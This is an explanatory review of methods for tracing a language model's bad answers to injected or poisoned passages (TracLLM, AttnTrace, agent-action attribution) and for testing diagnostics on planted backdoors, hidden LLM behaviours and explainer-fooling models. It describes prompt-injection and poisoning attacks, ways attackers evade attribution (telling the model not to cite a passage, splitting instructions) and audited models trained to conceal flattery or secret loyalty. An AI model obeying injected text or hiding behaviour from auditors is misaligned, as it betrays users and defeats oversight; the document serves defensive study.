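TracLLM also computes Shapley scores by averaging only the largest fifth of a group's contributions, because many orders contain little information about the group. In the split-message case, P2 contributes 1 when it joins after P1 and 0 when it joins before. Its ordinary Shapley value is 1/2, but the average of its largest contributions is 1. A real model's probabilities are noisy, so a harmless passage can look important if noise inflates its contribution in a few orders. Wang, Zou and colleagues chose a fifth instead of a twentieth to make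 the results more stable. In one test with five planted passages per question, averaging only the largest contributions raised the share of the named passages that were planted from 78% to as much as 90%.

TracLLM runs the search with three methods (scoring each passage alone, leave-one-out and Shapley values) and gives each passage the highest of its scores. This might help because the first two methods fail in opposite cases, as the table of three passages shows.

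Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that the search with Shapley values never drops a responsible passage if K is at least the number of responsible passages and either any one of them is enough to produce the answer or the model needs them all. Under these conditions, a group without a responsible passage scores exactly 0, and every other group scores more. The proof assumes exact Shapley values and an answer that either appears or doesn't. In practice, TracLLM estimates Shapley values from sampled orders and uses probabilities that shift slightly whenever the context changes.

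### How the methods compare

Wang, Zou and colleagues tested the methods mainly on Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. For prompt injection, they inserted an instruction at five random places in long documents, telling the model to give a wrong answer. The documents included collections of Wikipedia paragraphs from the MuSiQue dataset. For knowledge corruption, they used the PoisonedRAG attack to plant five false passages per question in databases of millions of texts. One of these databases came from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, and the model received 50 retrieved passages for each question.

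Each method had to select five passages. Precision is the share of those five that were planted, and recall is the share of the planted passages that the method selected.

| Method | MuSiQue, precision | MuSiQue, seconds per answer | NQ, precision | NQ, seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Self-citation | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
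| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.68 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| LIME/ContextCite | 0.72 | 411 | 0.83 | 180 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |

On NQ, recall equaled precision for every method, so TracLLM found 89% of the texts that PoisonedRAG had injected. On MuSiQue, its recall was 0.77, partly because an instruction could span two passages. This left about six passages to find, but each method could return only five.

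As the small case suggests, leave-one-out did badly because removing one planted text left four others to support the same bad answer. Five copies are close to the worst case for this method, so it would probably do better at finding a single injection than the table suggests.

The Shapley result on MuSiQue also fits the arithmetic. Wang, Zou and colleagues used only five orders there, to keep the computation time close to TracLLM's, and 3.4 out of five is 0.68. With 20 orders, Shapley values were about as precise as TracLLM, at 0.95 on MuSiQue and 0.89 on NQ, but took 1,876 and 304 seconds, so TracLLM's advantage over them is mostly speed.

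ContextCite looks weaker here than in its own paper, where Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because ranking one injected source first is easier than identifying all five copies.

In the table, scoring each passage alone nearly matched TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time, because every planted text worked by itself. Wang, Zou and colleagues also tried pairs of texts that had to work together. In one pair, the first text gave Bob's favourite phrase as "No idea" and the second told the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. In this prompt-injection test, scoring each passage alone found 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%. In a similar test of knowledge corruption, the figures were 36% and 91%. TracLLM's recall was also higher when the attacker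 had planted only one text, at 0.93 against 0.84 for injected instructions and 0.92 against 0.78 for false passages.

It therefore seems sensible to score each passage on its own first, which takes seconds, and then delete the highest-scoring ones and ask the question again. If the model still gives the bad answer, or if no passage scores highly on its own, the slower search is worth running.

Self-citation means asking a language model which passages led to the answer. It did much better with GPT-4o, a larger model, and found 88% of the planted texts on NQ. But it found only 50% when the attacker added "Do not cite this passage" to each text. The model reads the planted texts when it decides which passages to cite, so the attacker can use them to give it instructions.

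### Reading the model's attention

TracLLM is slow because it runs the model on many versions of the context. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with TracLLM, instead uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. It runs the context and the bad answer through the model once to get the attention from the answer's tokens to every token in every passage.

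Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already tried averaging these weights over each passage. The average worked almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on another small model, Phi-3-mini. Wang, Geng and colleagues identify two problems with the plain average. Attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens in a passage, such as full stops, so averaging over the whole passage dilutes the signal. When several passages support the same answer, the attention also spreads among them.

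AttnTrace scores a passage by averaging the attention on only the five tokens that receive the most. It also draws 30 random subsets of the context, each containing 40% of the passages, scores the passages in each subset, and averages each passage's scores. A smaller subset usually contains fewer copies competing for attention, so each copy gets more of it.

On NQ, AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 0.96 and took 8.5 seconds per answer, compared with 0.89 and 144 seconds for TracLLM. On HotpotQA, another question-answering dataset, it scored 0.95 against 0.80. The gain in accuracy was smaller for injected instructions, with a precision of 0.99 against 0.94 on MuSiQue, and it disappeared with a different model, Qwen-2-7B, where AttnTrace scored 0.93 and TracLLM 0.94. AttnTrace was faster in every case. It also matched or beat TracLLM, approximately, on pairs of texts that only worked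 in combination.

Attention doesn't measure the effect of deleting a passage, so a passage with a high score still has to be tested by deleting it. On MuSiQue, with three injected instructions, deleting the five passages identified using AttnTrace reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%.

Wang, Geng and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who optimised the planted text to produce the wrong answer while attracting little attention. AttnTrace ranked the planted text first every time the attack succeeded. The test was fairly small, with 50 questions and one planted text in each context. The attacker tried to reduce the average attention over all the planted tokens, but AttnTrace scores only the five that receive the most. An attack aimed at that score might do better.

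RAGOrigin, a method from *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), is faster still. In tests by Wang, Geng and colleagues, it found 99% of the planted texts on NQ in 3.7 seconds per answer. But it measures each text's contribution independently, and its recall fell to 0.28–0.37 when the attacker split an instruction into four parts. AttnTrace's recall on the same instructions was 0.77–0.87.

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for injected text without measuring what caused the answer. It divides the text into segments that each make sense on their own, identifies those containing injected instructions, and then finds the data injected with them. Jia, Liu and colleagues report accurate results on eight existing attacks and eight adaptive ones. When Wang, Geng and colleagues ran the method on long MuSiQue contexts, about 93% of the tokens it flagged were clean. They suspect that its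 detector had not been trained on long contexts. A search for instructions would also miss a planted false statement that contains no instruction.

### From answers to actions

A language model that works as an agent can send emails or make payments by calling tools, so the output to explain may be an action. *CausalArmor* (2026) applies leave-one-out to the logarithm of the action's probability. For an action Y and a part X of the context C, the score is

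Δ = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

In normal use, the user's request has the largest score. After a successful injection, a span of outside text scores much higher than the request, whose score is often close to zero. Leave-one-out has the same weakness here as before, so an attacker who plants the same instruction twice might keep both copies' scores low.

*AttriGuard* (2026) tests whether each of an agent's tool calls follows from the user's request or from outside text the agent has read. According to *AgentSentry* (2026), *AttriGuard* does this by rerunning the agent with a version of the outside text that is less able to steer it.

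An injection can also take several steps to cause harm, which makes its origin harder to find. *AgentTracer* (2026) reports a test on 100 attacks averaging four tool calls each. Its method first organises the agent's logs into a structured form, and it found where the injection entered in 94% of the attacks. Codex and OpenClaw, two AI agents that searched the raw logs, scored 24 and 25 percentage points lower.

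Researchers have also begun to use these methods on training data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) compares ContextCite, TracLLM, AttnTrace and other ways to find which fine-tuning files caused a model to write malicious code. ContextCite, for example, treats the candidate files as passages in the prompt. But a file may affect the model differently in a prompt than in training, so a high score is only indirect evidence that training on the file caused the malicious code.

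### Before blaming a passage

Tracing a bad answer is useful only once somebody knows that it is bad, for example from a user's complaint or a fact-checking program. A correct answer also has a most influential passage, and its scores look much the same. *PIShield* (2025) describes attribution-based defences in general as tools for investigating attacks that something else has detected.

Attribution can still make a separate detector more useful. Wang, Geng and colleagues tested the prompt-injection detector DataSentinel on long contexts, and it flagged every one, including the clean ones. When they gave it only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of the clean contexts and missed 0% to 21% of the attacks, depending on the attack type. A 6% false-alarm rate is still high if attacks are rare.

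The investigator also has to choose K, the number of passages to look for. With K = 5 and a single injected instruction, TracLLM's precision was 0.24, so nearly four of the five passages it flagged were not malicious. If K is too small, the search misses some malicious passages. Wang, Zou and colleagues suggest deleting the flagged passages, asking the question again, and repeating the search until the answer changes. With ten injected copies and K = 5, this took 2.1 runs on average and found 80% of the malicious passages.

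On NQ, with three planted texts per question, the model gave the attacker's answer to 50% of the questions. After Wang, Zou and colleagues deleted the five texts that TracLLM had identified, it did so for 7%, close to the 5% they measured without any attack. Deleting passages can change an answer by accident, so when investigating a single answer, the investigator can delete five random passages instead and check that the model still gives the bad answer.

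Many commercial models don't reveal the probability of a given answer. For these models, TracLLM can instead use BLEU, which measures how much the wording of two texts overlaps. The investigator asks the question again with only part of the context and uses BLEU to compare the new answer with the bad one. This works with any model that returns text, although the same wrong answer in different words would get a lower score.

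AttnTrace needs attention weights, which closed models keep private, so Wang, Geng and colleagues ran the context and the closed model's answer through Llama 3.1-8B and used its attention weights instead. In one test, GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 60% of the time, but never did after they deleted the five passages identified from Llama's weights. They also used Llama to trace a review that GPT-4o-mini had written of an 18,350-word research paper. AttnTrace took 36 seconds, and the passage it ranked highest contained a hidden instruction to write a positive review. Because the attention weights come from Llama, an investigator who can still query the model that gave the answer should delete the identified passages and check whether its answer changes.

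Sometimes no passage is responsible, because the model learned the wrong answer in training. Asking the question without any context can reveal this. If the bad answer is still likely, the passages may have had little effect.

A passage may also cause a bad answer without being part of an attack. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews advised people whose cheese kept sliding off their pizza to mix glue into the sauce. Wang, Zou and colleagues collected 303 comments from the Reddit discussion behind that advice and used TracLLM to find the one most responsible. TracLLM identified the right comment, which somebody had written as a joke, but its score doesn't show whether a comment was meant as a joke or as an attack.

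## Testing the diagnostic on planted faults

An investigator who blames a gift message or a web page for a model's bad behaviour may never learn whether the diagnosis was right, because attackers rarely disclose their triggers and an innocent cause can be hard to confirm. The best available way to check a diagnostic method is to plant a fault and see whether the method finds it, since whoever planted it knows the right answer.

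Planting a fault tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the output. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) warn in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that finding such triggers may be much easier than debugging a real system. Success on planted faults is a minimum requirement for a diagnostic, but it doesn't guarantee success in a real case.

### Running the test

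1. Choose faults like the ones the investigator fears. For the fraud model, these might be triggers made of one, two or three features, some common and some rare.
2. Train tampered and clean models with the same code and settings, varying the random seed. A test without clean models can't measure false alarms.
3. Check that each planted fault works and that the clean models don't have it. Some backdoors fail to take hold in training, and a method shouldn't lose marks for missing a fault that isn't there.
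4. Give the models, in random order, to someone who doesn't know which ones are tampered. This person gets only the data and access that a real investigator would have, and judges each model by an alarm rule fixed beforehand.
5. Reveal the answers, and report the detections for each type of fault and the false alarms on clean models.

The data given to the investigator in the fourth step can decide the result. Suppose the rule for the fraud example is to raise an alarm if SHAP gives a harmless feature an attribution above 0.1 in either direction. If the investigator receives a risky payment with the trigger, B and C get −0.342 each, and the test records a detection. If none of the explained payments has the trigger, the largest attribution for B or C is 0.038, and the test records a miss, even though the model and method are the same. Marking a trigger that is present in the data is easier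 than discovering one that the investigator has never seen, so a good result on the first task is little evidence of success on the second.

Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a method finds a share p of n planted faults, the Wilson formula gives an approximate 95% interval for its true detection rate, with z = 1.96:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
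|---|---|
| 18 of 20 backdoors found | 70% to 97% |
| 180 of 200 backdoors found | 85% to 93% |
| No false alarms on 20 clean models | 0% to 16% |
| No false alarms on 200 clean models | 0% to 2% |

The formula treats the models as independent samples of the faults the investigator will meet, but 20 models with the same trigger and different seeds are closer to one test repeated 20 times.

A method can also overfit to the faults its designers used to develop it. Reese and colleagues report that the TrojAI test team investigated this problem in submitted detectors, and also studied how well the detectors handled natural trojans and triggers that seldom work. Anyone running a smaller test can check for overfitting by holding back some types of fault until the method's settings are final.

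### Marking a trigger that is already in the image

In *What Do You See?*, an early benchmark of this kind, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) planted backdoors in 36 image classifiers of three designs. Half of the models had one trigger, a grey square, and the other half had eight triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture. They then used seven methods to explain the models' misclassifications of images with a trigger, drawing on a set of 100 test images. Four of the methods use gradients, while LIME, occlusion and feature ablation only query the model. Occlusion slides a window across the image, masks the area under it and records how the output changes.

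The most relevant of their measures are overlap and the correction rate. Overlap is the area shared by the marked box and the trigger, divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match. The correction rate is the share of images that the model classifies correctly after the researchers replace the marked area with the same area of the original image. The table shows three of the methods on VGG-16, one of the three designs, with the trigger in the bottom right corner.

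| Trigger size in pixels | LIME, overlap | LIME, corrected | Occlusion, overlap | Occlusion, corrected | Plain gradients, overlap | Plain gradients, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by 20 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 40 by 40 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 60 by 60 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

LIME marked enough of the trigger to correct nearly every image when the trigger was small, but only 60% of images when it was largest. A larger trigger is easier for a person to see, but LIME has to mark more of the image to cover it, and Lin and colleagues found that the part left behind could still cause the misclassification.

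An explanation can have low overlap with the trigger and still correct the model's output. If a marked box of 40 by 40 pixels contains a 20-by-20 trigger, the overlap is 400 / 1,600 = 0.25, yet restoring the box removes the trigger completely. Grad-CAM, a gradient method that produces coarse heatmaps, had an overlap of 0.16 on one model and corrected every image. Such a result may be enough to show an investigator which object to examine, but it would not provide an exact copy of the trigger.

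The trigger's position also affects the results. When Lin and colleagues moved the largest trigger from the corner to random places, occlusion's correction rate on VGG-16 fell from 0.45 to 0.09, partly because its window moves in fixed steps. A test that always puts the trigger in the same corner can therefore make a method look better than it is.

Lin and colleagues conclude that LIME reveals the entire trigger region. It often did so on individual images, but its average overlap did not exceed 0.70 on any of the 36 models. They did not test SHAP. They also did not explain images on clean models, so their results contain no false-alarm rate. Computing their correction rate requires the untouched original image, which an investigator in a real case usually doesn't have.

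In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object that this design cannot guarantee that the prediction changed only because of the trigger. They also consider overlap too insensitive a measure. The triggers in their own benchmark, BackX, are semi-transparent watermarks or invisible changes that differ from image to image. They restore a fixed percentage of the pixels, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and check how often the attack still works. They also measure the share of the trigger's pixels among those marked.

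BackX tests nine methods, all of which use the network's internals, on three image datasets. Methods that rely directly on gradients tended to do best, while those that add up gradients along a path from a reference image gave more consistent results across datasets. Every method was better at lowering the score of the attacker's class than at restoring the score of the true class. A model might therefore stop classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign but still not classify it correctly.

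Making the watermark more visible did not make it easier for the methods to locate. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues suggest that a clear trigger is so easy to learn that the network needs little fine adjustment to respond to it. They also found that results depend on settings that papers often leave unstated. Direct gradient methods did better when the researchers ignored the sign of each attribution, and most path-based methods did better when explaining raw class scores instead of probabilities. Someone comparing two methods could reverse their ranking by choosing these settings after seeing the results.

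Yang, Akhtar and colleagues leave LIME, SHAP and occlusion out of BackX because they consider them unreliable and slow. They recommend "perturbation-based" methods for defending against backdoors, but they seem to mean methods such as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

Casper, Li and colleagues did test LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, along with 13 other methods, and the results were much less encouraging. For each of two models, they explained 100 images containing a planted patch and measured how well each heatmap correlated with the patch's true position. They compared the methods with an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using the model. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. LIME and a sampled version of Shapley values were modestly better than it on average, but the researchers do not list KernelSHAP among the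 better methods.

These results conflict less with those of Lin and colleagues than they first appear to. The patches were 64 by 64 pixels, close to the size at which LIME corrected only 60% of images on VGG-16. Correlation also penalises a heatmap for marking too wide an area, but the correction rate does not.

The edge detector is a useful idea for other kinds of data too. For payments, a similar baseline would rank features by how rare their values are. On a risky payment with the trigger, this baseline puts B and C first because each is present in only a tenth of payments, while A is present in half. SHAP also puts B and C first, so it adds nothing to the ranking of features for that payment. SHAP does better on the clean model, where it gives B and C exactly zero while the baseline still puts them first.

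### When the investigator doesn't know what to look for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) directly compared normal models with faulty ones that had learned shortcuts from altered training images. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. For each task, the researchers added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only.

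They checked every model before using it. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model had not assigned to the affected class, added the signal, and measured the share that the model then assigned to that class. A model counted as faulty if this share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. The same calculation gives 1 for the tampered fraud model and 0 for the clean one.

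Adebayo and colleagues tested four gradient-based attribution methods by comparing heatmaps with a standard measure of visual similarity. On its scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They asked three questions:

- If the signal is known, does the faulty model's heatmap for an image with the signal resemble an ideal map that marks only the signal? A high value is good.
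- If the signal is unknown, do the faulty and normal models give similar heatmaps for images without it? A high value is bad, because nothing would alert the investigator.
- Does a method raise false alarms? One version of this measure compares the normal model's heatmap, for an image with the signal, with the same ideal map. A high value is bad, because the normal model doesn't use the signal.

| Results for the hospital tag | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
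|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, false alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Bone age, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Dog breeds, known signal | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, false alarm | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dog breeds, unknown signal | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The methods marked the tag fairly well when it was the cause, but they also marked it when the model ignored it. With plain gradients on dog breeds, the normal model's heatmaps were closer to the ideal map than the faulty model's (0.76 against 0.71). An investigator who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about which model they had. The methods had even more trouble with the blurred background, where the known-signal values on bone age ranged from 0.13 to 0.21.

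Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown signal. The evidence is clearest for guided backpropagation, which gave similar heatmaps for faulty and normal models. The values of 0.35 to 0.42 for the other methods are harder to interpret, because two normal models trained with different seeds might also give different heatmaps. Even if the difference were real, the investigator could not tell from it that a hospital tag was the cause, and someone who receives a single model has no normal version to compare it with.

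The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It revealed the models' reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as regions of the hand, the faulty models looked like normal ones. Concept activation was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

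Training-point ranking estimates which training images most affected a prediction. When the researchers explained a prediction for an image containing the signal, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it. An investigator therefore has to choose such an image, which requires some idea of what the signal is.

### What people did with the explanations

In the same study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants learned in advance about possible misleading signals. Each participant saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept activation scores, ranked training images or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

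| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model, whichever explanation method it used. SmoothGrad and concept activation lowered the model's median rating from 4 to 3, so these explanations may have caused some unease, but 3 is the middle of the scale. Even among participants who knew about the possible signals, only those given concept activation scores rejected the faulty model.

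About half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and only 51 were researchers or practitioners in the field. Specialists might do better. The study measured willingness to recommend a model, which is only an indirect sign that someone has identified what is wrong with it.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, but part of their result should apply to both. No explanation method can attribute a prediction to a tag that isn't in the image. Similarly, SHAP does not reveal the fraud model's backdoor when neither the payment being explained nor the reference data contain the trigger.

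The false-alarm result is less likely to carry over to LIME and SHAP. They measure how the output changes when features change, so a feature the model ignores should get a weight close to zero, apart from sampling noise and any side effects of the replacement. Gradient heatmaps lack this safeguard, and some depend surprisingly little on the network's later layers. A separate test is needed to find out how people would use LIME or SHAP displays without a warning. They may not do much better, since they would still have to decide which of many plausible highlights was wrong.

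### Discovering the trigger

In their main experiment, Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 triggers in one ImageNet classifier. Four were patches, four were styles that changed the look of the whole image, such as jaguar fur, and four were everyday objects, such as a fork. They withheld the triggered images and applied nine methods of feature synthesis, which construct images that push the model towards a chosen class. Some build the images from nothing, and one searches a large collection of natural pictures for pieces to paste in.

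One thousand people were split into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. Participants chose each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49% of the time. That means about 42% recognised the trigger, assuming the rest guessed at random. None of the methods helped people find the style triggers.

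A follow-up competition, which asked entrants to name four other triggers in the same model without a list of options, had better results. The triggers were all natural objects. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that two of the five entries named all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Overall, 15 of the 20 guesses were right, even though these triggers worked on only 18% to 40% of images.

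One entry wrongly guessed that boxing gloves were the trigger for "punching bag" and that a barrel was the trigger for "drum". The model may have learned these associations from ordinary training data rather than from the planted fault, which is the difficulty with natural triggers described in the first section.

Unlike a real investigator, the entrants knew that the model had been tampered with, how many secret triggers it contained and that each was a natural object. Their methods also started from a chosen class, while a real investigator might have to search all 1,000. Both entries with four correct answers compared the tampered model with a clean one, which again shows that a trusted earlier version can be valuable. Style triggers remained hard to find.

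A 2023 competition on language models gave entrants the bad outputs and asked them to recover the planted phrases that produced them. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best methods recovered about 16%, roughly the same as randomly sampling sentences from text like the example triggers. The searches also found phrases that produced the bad outputs although nobody had planted them, and these unintended triggers were hard to distinguish from the planted ones. Anyone designing a test should decide beforehand whether finding such a phrase counts as a success. It probably should if the operator wants to know whether the model is safe to use.

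More recent tests use an AI agent as the investigator. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't disclose the behaviour when asked directly. The agent examined them with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, which is closer to questioning the model than to attribution.

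How the researchers planted the behaviour greatly affected how hard the models were to audit. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made the agent's task harder. A detection rate measured with one planting technique may therefore be far too optimistic for another.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a way to expose hidden behaviours without knowing what triggers them. The auditor trains a limited set of the model's parameters on a small, fixed collection of prompts and answers, which need not closely match the hidden behaviour. The method worked in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it properly with other auditing methods. Because it changes the model, it isn't a post-hoc explanation, and an auditor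 should run it on a copy.

All of these tests used images or text. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency competition to identify triggers in models that forecast several measurements over time, and says this area needs more work. None of the tests used tabular payment data, so a bank can't use them to estimate its detection rate.

A bank could run its own test with fairly little computing, perhaps using 200 tampered models, because a decision-tree model usually trains much faster than an image network. Some of the clean models should be trained on data with harmless oddities, such as the gift-card scheme. The bank should report alarms on those models separately and count how many its staff could resolve by checking the order records.

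## Checking that the explanation itself can be trusted

Testing a method on planted faults shows how well it works in general, but an investigator also has to decide whether to believe a particular explanation. It may mislead by chance, because LIME and most versions of SHAP rely on random samples. Another sound method that measures something slightly different might have pointed to a different feature. Someone who controls the model or the reference data may also have made the explanation misleading, which researchers have shown is possible with LIME, SHAP and partial dependence. Taking more samples reduces the effect of chance but doesn't help with the other two problems.

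### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two of them almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the results conflict. They usually counted results as conflicting when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. The 84% comes from these 25 interviews, although *Position* (2026) cites it as the result of a large study.

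Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods directly: LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on gradients. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods gave some defendants negatively correlated feature rankings. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the word in fewer than a tenth of the top 11 positions. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much better on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across image segments. Sampling noise can't explain much of the disagreement on COMPAS, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the results settled, and computed KernelSHAP exactly from all 128 subsets of the features.

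In a separate study, 25 people looked at pairs of explanations and said which one they would rely on if the two conflicted. About a third of their reasons concerned the method itself, such as its theory or how recent the paper was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, 12 (86%) had a personal rule of thumb or no way to settle them, and only two suggested measuring fidelity.

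Intuition is a poor way to judge explanations when looking for an attack. A good trigger is something nobody expects to matter, so an analyst relying on intuition may well reject a correct explanation that attributes the model's output to a gift message.

### Why sound methods disagree

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreements between methods of the same kind to two choices: how a method treats features that act together, and how it handles correlated features when it removes one. The section on SHAP covered the second choice. The fraud example shows the first, because three reasonable measures give very different results for the triggered payment, even with the same reference data and no sampling.

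| What the measure records | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change when the feature joins first | +0.297 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| Average change over all orders (SHAP) | +0.189 | −0.342 | −0.342 |
| Change when the feature joins last | 0 | −0.720 | −0.720 |

A looks most important in the first row but has no importance in the last. Both rows are correct, because B has its full effect only once C is in place.

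GRANITE splits the data into regions where such measures agree. If the reference data contain only the 100 payments with C, the three values for B are −0.45, −0.585 and −0.72. If they contain only the 50 payments with both A and C, all three are −0.72. Among the 900 payments without C, all three are zero. The split on C therefore shows that B's effect depends on C. *XALIGN* (2026) argues more generally for using disagreement to understand the model. GRANITE might miss a rare trigger, because it chooses its splits by the average disagreement over the data, and a rare combination adds little to that average.

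Attributions can also disagree because they come from different models. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), models that make the same predictions can have different attributions, for example when one is tree-based and the other linear. If a supplier has switched from one type to the other, changed attributions are weak evidence of tampering.

Sarpong and Commey argue that conflicting explanations each depend on their own assumptions, so it is usually wrong to ask which one is correct. They want authors to report those assumptions along with the attributions. An investigator's report should at least state the reference data, what replaced each absent feature and how the method sampled its inputs.

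### Repeating the explanation

The easiest safeguard is to run the explanation several times with different random seeds and report the spread as well as the average. Suppose SHAP estimates B's attribution on the triggered payment by sampling orders in which the features join. The change when B joins ranges from −0.045 to −0.720, with a standard deviation of about 0.30. An estimate from 25 random orders will typically be off by about 0.06, and one from 100 orders by about 0.03. A run that gives B −0.38 and C −0.31 therefore doesn't show that B matters more.

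LIME may need more repeats, since it was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP in Patel's income study. But even a result with little noise can depend on how the data is prepared. Across Patel's six ways of grouping ages, SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than its noise every time, with a median change between 2.4 and 59 times the noise. Before comparing two versions of a model, the investigator should therefore check that both received data in the same form.

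### Independent data and plausible samples

The reference data should come from a source the suspect party has never had access to. A bank checking a supplier's model could use its own past payments, provided the supplier never handled them. The bank should also run the explanation software itself and check that it doesn't average over the training data instead of the reference data, as some fast methods for decision trees do.

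The next safeguard is to keep the sampled inputs plausible. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, describe two earlier explainers that do this and reduced the effect of tampering. Neighborhood SHAP uses reference records similar to the one it explains. CLIME, a variant of LIME, follows rules about which combinations of feature values are possible, but an expert has to write the rules and the features must be discrete.

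As with the plots, restricting the samples can hide a trigger that never appears in real data, so the investigator should run the explanation with and without the restriction.

### Comparing real inputs with sampled ones

Carmichael and Scheirer also test whether a model treats sampled inputs differently from real ones. The test needs only the model's decisions, not its scores:

1. Collect real records independently, set some aside for testing, and query the model on all of them.
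2. Use the explanation method's own sampling to create variants of the test records, and query the model on those too.
3. For each test record and each variant, find the most similar records among those not set aside, and check whether the model gave them the same decision.
4. Compare the results for the real records with those for the variants.

The third step gives each input a score:

score = distance to neighbours with the other decision / (distance to neighbours with the same decision + distance to neighbours with the other decision)

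A score near 1 means the model's decision on this case matches its decisions on the most similar real ones. The final measure is roughly the average score of the real records minus that of the variants, so a large value means the model treats sampled inputs unusually.

Carmichael and Scheirer tried this on three datasets about criminal justice, credit and crime rates. For each explanation method, they tested five models designed to mislead it and three that were not.

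| Explanation method | Gap for honest models | Gap for deceptive models |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

A threshold between the two ranges catches every deceptive model without a false alarm. The gap between the ranges is wide with SHAP, but with LIME the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, and an investigator with an unfamiliar model would not know to choose that value. The test also included only three honest models. With no false alarms among the three, the Wilson formula in the previous section gives a 95% interval of 0% to 56% for the true false-alarm rate. The models were simple rules based on one or two features, so a complicated honest model might behave much more oddly on sampled inputs.

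The test doesn't need many real records. On COMPAS, the scores were almost as good with 10% of the data, and the measured gap became fairly steady with more than about 1,000 variants per record.

Carmichael and Scheirer use the same scores to repair explanations, discarding variants with very low scores and drawing new ones until they have enough. On COMPAS, the repaired explanations showed a deceptive model's reliance on race, which the ordinary explanations had missed.

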